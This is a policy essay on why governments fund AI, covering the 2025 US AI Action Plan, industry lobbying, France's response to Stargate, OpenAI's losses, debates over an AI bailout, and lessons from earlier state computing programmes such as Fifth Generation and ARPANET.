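The finished plan, which the White House released in July 2025, opens by describing America as racing for "global dominance" in AI. It called for building AI infrastructure faster and for faster government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. In 2026 a Pentagon official cited the plan as a reason to build the "AI Arsenal", for which the department wanted $29.5 billion. The department was thus supporting a budget request with an argument from a company's submission made little more than a year earlier.

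This sequence shows that OpenAI and the government agreed, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI persuaded the government. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and many other companies wanted the same things. The AI Now Institute itself points out that Biden's officials had already backed faster building, though with conditions on security and renewable energy. OpenAI also made requests on copyright, but the written plan has no proposal on it. OpenAI probably gave officials a convenient justification more than it changed their minds.

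### Lobbying and sincerity

Technology companies have spent heavily on political influence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain the lead in AI. Several officials also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

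Scale AI shows how a company can gain from the race it describes. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that the country that could integrate new technology into its armed forces fastest would win. The company had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president "America Must Win the AI War".

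But the companies want different policies. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both companies say their position is the way to beat China. The race argument may therefore help explain why AI gets so much money and attention, but it cannot explain why officials choose one policy over the other.

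A sales pitch is also difficult to distinguish from a sincere belief, because both can lead to the same behaviour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He has profited from the idea, but someone who sincerely believed it would invest in the same things.

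Private conversations suggest that many officials were sincere about the race with China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, whatever those officials said in public. Officials who only found the race useful as a public justification would have had less reason to dwell on it in private.

Some critics also have financial ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it funded research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy towards China. Neither Transformer's funding nor Wang's contract makes either argument wrong.

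### How one country's spending becomes another's reason

France's response to Stargate, the private American data-centre project, is the clearest recent example of one country copying another. In February 2025, a month after Stargate's launch, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for AI in France and described them as the French equivalent of Stargate. Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, so at first Macron was matching an announcement rather than a public budget. The European Commission announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories at about the same time.

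Suppliers gain customers when governments decide they need what their neighbours have bought. The AI Now Institute traces the term "sovereign AI" to Nvidia, which sells chips to countries that want their own computing capacity. The institute suggests that these sales also protect Nvidia if the large American cloud firms start buying less.

Copying could also turn a one-sided race into a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race, whatever its current aims, if Americans keep saying that it is already racing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

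Another explanation, besides copying, is that European governments began to fear losing access to American services after the disputes over Starlink and the International Criminal Court's email. They might have wanted data centres of their own even if no other country had announced any.

### AI companies' finances

OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly but does not cover its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

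Young companies often lose money while they build, so losses like these do not show that a company will fail. The outcome depends on whether customers eventually pay more than it costs to serve them and develop each new model. In *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, calls the business model "very cost-intensive up front" and its eventual profits very unproven.

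The economist Servaas Storm (2025) is more pessimistic. He argues that the $5 trillion companies plan to invest in data centres from 2026 to 2030 will not pay off, because costs will rise faster than revenue and companies will have to borrow on a huge scale. The planned investment averages $1 trillion a year, which is 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. But OpenAI is only one of many companies that will earn money from these data centres, and Google and Meta also use theirs to run search and advertising.

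Storm also argues that building ever-larger models cannot produce AGI. He wrote that a year ago, before AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This argument now looks weaker than his argument about revenue, because solving such problems doesn't mean a model will earn back its training costs.

### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Serious debate about a government rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the debt that pays for data centres. Lenders would charge less interest with such a guarantee because the government would repay them if the borrower could not. After criticism, Friar said she had not meant to ask for one, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no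 federal bailout for AI.

The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter to members of Congress, says the industry's leaders "are not even pretending they don't want a rescue". That is unfair to Altman, who had publicly denied wanting one. But the letter also says that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. Tax credits for a profitable industry are ordinary industrial policy, but government support is harder to distinguish from a rescue when the company receiving it spends twice what it earns.

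Both the left and the right oppose a rescue, for different reasons. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis tell Democrats that they could build a lasting majority by refusing to save the industry if it collapses (*An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, 2026). After Democrats won the midterms, the Revolving Door Project asked them to rule out public funds under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Sherer wants policymakers to prepare for the industry's demands before a crash (*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute). On the right, Kyrylenko objects that public stakes in AI companies would concentrate even more power in Washington (*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, 2026).

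The AI Now Institute thinks the rescue has already begun. Its leaders wrote in November 2025 that fast-tracked infrastructure, guaranteed contracts and exemptions from regulation give AI companies a "taxpayer-funded insurance policy" (AI Now Institute, 2025). In *Too Big to Fail*, the institute calls current policy "akin to industry bailouts" but riskier than rescuing banks or carmakers, because the AI market is more speculative and its value to the public is unproven.

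The comparison uses "bailout" loosely, since the word normally means giving money to a company that would otherwise collapse. A ministry that buys software at the market price is a customer, and a faster building permit costs taxpayers very little. Loan guarantees are much closer to a bailout. The institute's point about incentives is stronger. If lenders expect the government to step in, they will lend at lower rates, companies will build more, and a later failure will do more damage, which makes a rescue more likely even if nobody promised one.

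The idea that a single AI company is too strategic to fail is weak. If one failed, its data centres and models would still exist, and someone could buy them cheaply, as buyers did with fibre-optic networks after the dot-com crash. The government could block a sale to a hostile state. The Pentagon also has agreements with eight frontier AI companies, so it could probably manage without any one of them.

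The case for intervention would be stronger if banks and insurers had lent so much to AI companies that the losses threatened other borrowers. Even then, the government could protect the financial system and let the AI companies' shareholders lose their money.

### What earlier programmes achieved

Governments have funded computing on the strength of promises before. The table lists three cases that sceptics often cite and two that supporters prefer.

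| Case | Public money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan (1982–92) | More than $400 million | Computers that reason and converse | Working research machines, but no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing, United States (1983–93) | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
| British AI after the Lighthill report (1973–83) | Funding cuts | To stop paying for promises that had failed | Money saved, but research capacity lost |
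| ARPANET, United States (from 1966) | About $1 million to start | To let researchers share distant computers | Became the basis of the internet |
| Integrated circuits, United States (from 1962) | Purchases of nearly all early output | Lighter computers for missiles and spacecraft | Average price fell from $50 to $2.33 by 1968 |

The response to Japan's Fifth Generation project is a strong example of governments copying one another. DARPA's leaders used Japan's plans to help persuade Congress to pay for the Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain responded in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey Programme, which included £200 million of public money. The Japanese project later failed to achieve its main goals.

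DARPA planned to demonstrate machine intelligence in a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found in their 2002 history, *Strategic Computing*, that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. But it helped develop computers with many processors working at once, an approach that later became essential to AI. DARPA also often cites DART, a planning tool that grew out of its AI research and helped the military schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's own officials later estimated that DART's savings had repaid three decades of AI funding.

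The British case shows that promises do not always sustain funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He was largely right about the AI of his day. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities to check grew too fast. The council then withdrew support for AI research from most universities.

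The cut in British funding also did harm that nobody could measure at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, who finished his doctorate in Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States. His work on neural networks earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Large-scale British funding returned with Alvey, more because of the Japanese announcement than because of any change in the results Lighthill had criticised.

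ARPANET and integrated circuits were spectacular successes. The government spent money on both before anyone had proved their wider benefits, but it had a specific use in mind for each. The Air Force needed computers light enough to guide a missile, and engineers could test within a few years whether the new chips worked. Texas Instruments and Fairchild had already developed the integrated circuit, and the government's main contribution was to buy it when it was too expensive for almost anyone else. Chips did go on to transform civilisation, but officials could justify the purchase without believing that they would.

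These examples support funding AI for defined tasks before the results are certain. They offer less support for the Pentagon's sovereign AI request, because it specifies the computing to buy but not the military problem to solve.

Five famous cases cannot show how often such programmes succeed. If a government backed 100 technologies and ten succeeded, a writer who picked two of the successes and three of the failures would report a 40% success rate instead of the true 10%. To estimate the true rate, a researcher would have to list every comparable programme and define success before looking at the results.

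Whether a project counts as a success also depends on when someone judges it, since neural networks looked like a poor investment for decades. Even an accurate success rate would be of limited use, because a single success on the scale of the internet could pay for many failures.

Brown and Michael's account of how people use old predictions also applies to this debate. Supporters of AI spending remember ARPANET, opponents remember the Fifth Generation, and each side presents what it remembers as the lesson of history.

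### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the spending argue that relying on promises is not a fault, because nobody can measure the results of research that has not been done. They are right to say this against a general complaint about hype. The sociologists would agree, because in their account new technologies attract support through expectations. But defenders have no good answer when a promise never becomes a requirement that someone can check. A funder could have said by 1970 whether ARPANET had connected its first computers, whereas nobody today could say what would count as failure for the $46 billion.

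Another reply challenges the premise about measured returns by comparing AI spending to insurance. A family that buys fire insurance has not wasted its money if the house does not burn down that year, and small returns so far likewise do not prove that a government has spent too much. The comparison works well for trained staff, secure computers and early access to models, which would help in many emergencies. It works less well for chips, because insurance has to pay out when it is needed, and chips bought in 2027 may be obsolete when the emergency comes. Governments also have no past record from which to estimate the chance of AGI, while insurers know roughly how often houses burn.

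The comparison with insurance fails more seriously when rivals are watching. A country that buys computing capacity in case its rival is racing may convince the rival that it has to race, whereas a family's insurance policy doesn't make its neighbour's house more likely to burn. The purchase then increases the danger it was meant to guard against.

The claim that spending exceeds measured returns is plausible for the largest requests but hard to prove for the money governments have actually spent. The roughly $5.9 billion that the American government openly spent on AI in 2024 was about 0.02% of national output. A benefit of that size would be too small to see in productivity statistics, and much of the money went to research that could take ten years to produce anything. Critics can show that governments have not measured enough returns to justify the spending, which is a fair complaint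 but a weaker claim than saying that the returns do not exist.

Some forecasts that once looked excessive have come true, which challenges the idea that promises are a poor substitute for evidence. In 2021, a group of paid forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The actual score was about 50%. By 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians could not. Anyone who judged AI by its measured results in 2021 would have badly underestimated what it could do five years later.

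Forecasts about the use of AI have a less impressive record. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it did not. These examples are as selective as the five programmes in the table. Still, they suggest that promises about what AI can do deserve more trust than promises about how soon it will change the economy. Governments will not see most of their expected returns until the promised economic changes happen.

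The last common reply is that people who profit from a claim can still be right. Drug companies profit from drugs that work, so regulators require trials rather than assume the drugs are useless. The gains that AI's promoters make from the spending are well documented, but on their own they only give governments a reason to check the promoters' claims.

How much a financial interest in the claims should worry anyone therefore depends on who has checked them. In cybersecurity, AISI, which has nothing to sell, found that the strongest models could break into its hardest test network. The financial interest is a much bigger problem in military targeting, where most of the impressive figures come from the companies and units that built or used the systems, and no outsider has run a fair comparison.

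None of these replies addresses the premise that states copy one another's spending. Defenders can say that the rivalry is real, and Graylin agrees, but that gives a state reason to find out what its rival is doing, not to match whatever the rival announces. A finance ministry could check its reasoning by asking whether it would still want a data centre if no other country had announced one. A European ministry worried about losing its cloud services might say yes. The British ministers who launched Alvey in response to Japan would have found it harder to say yes.
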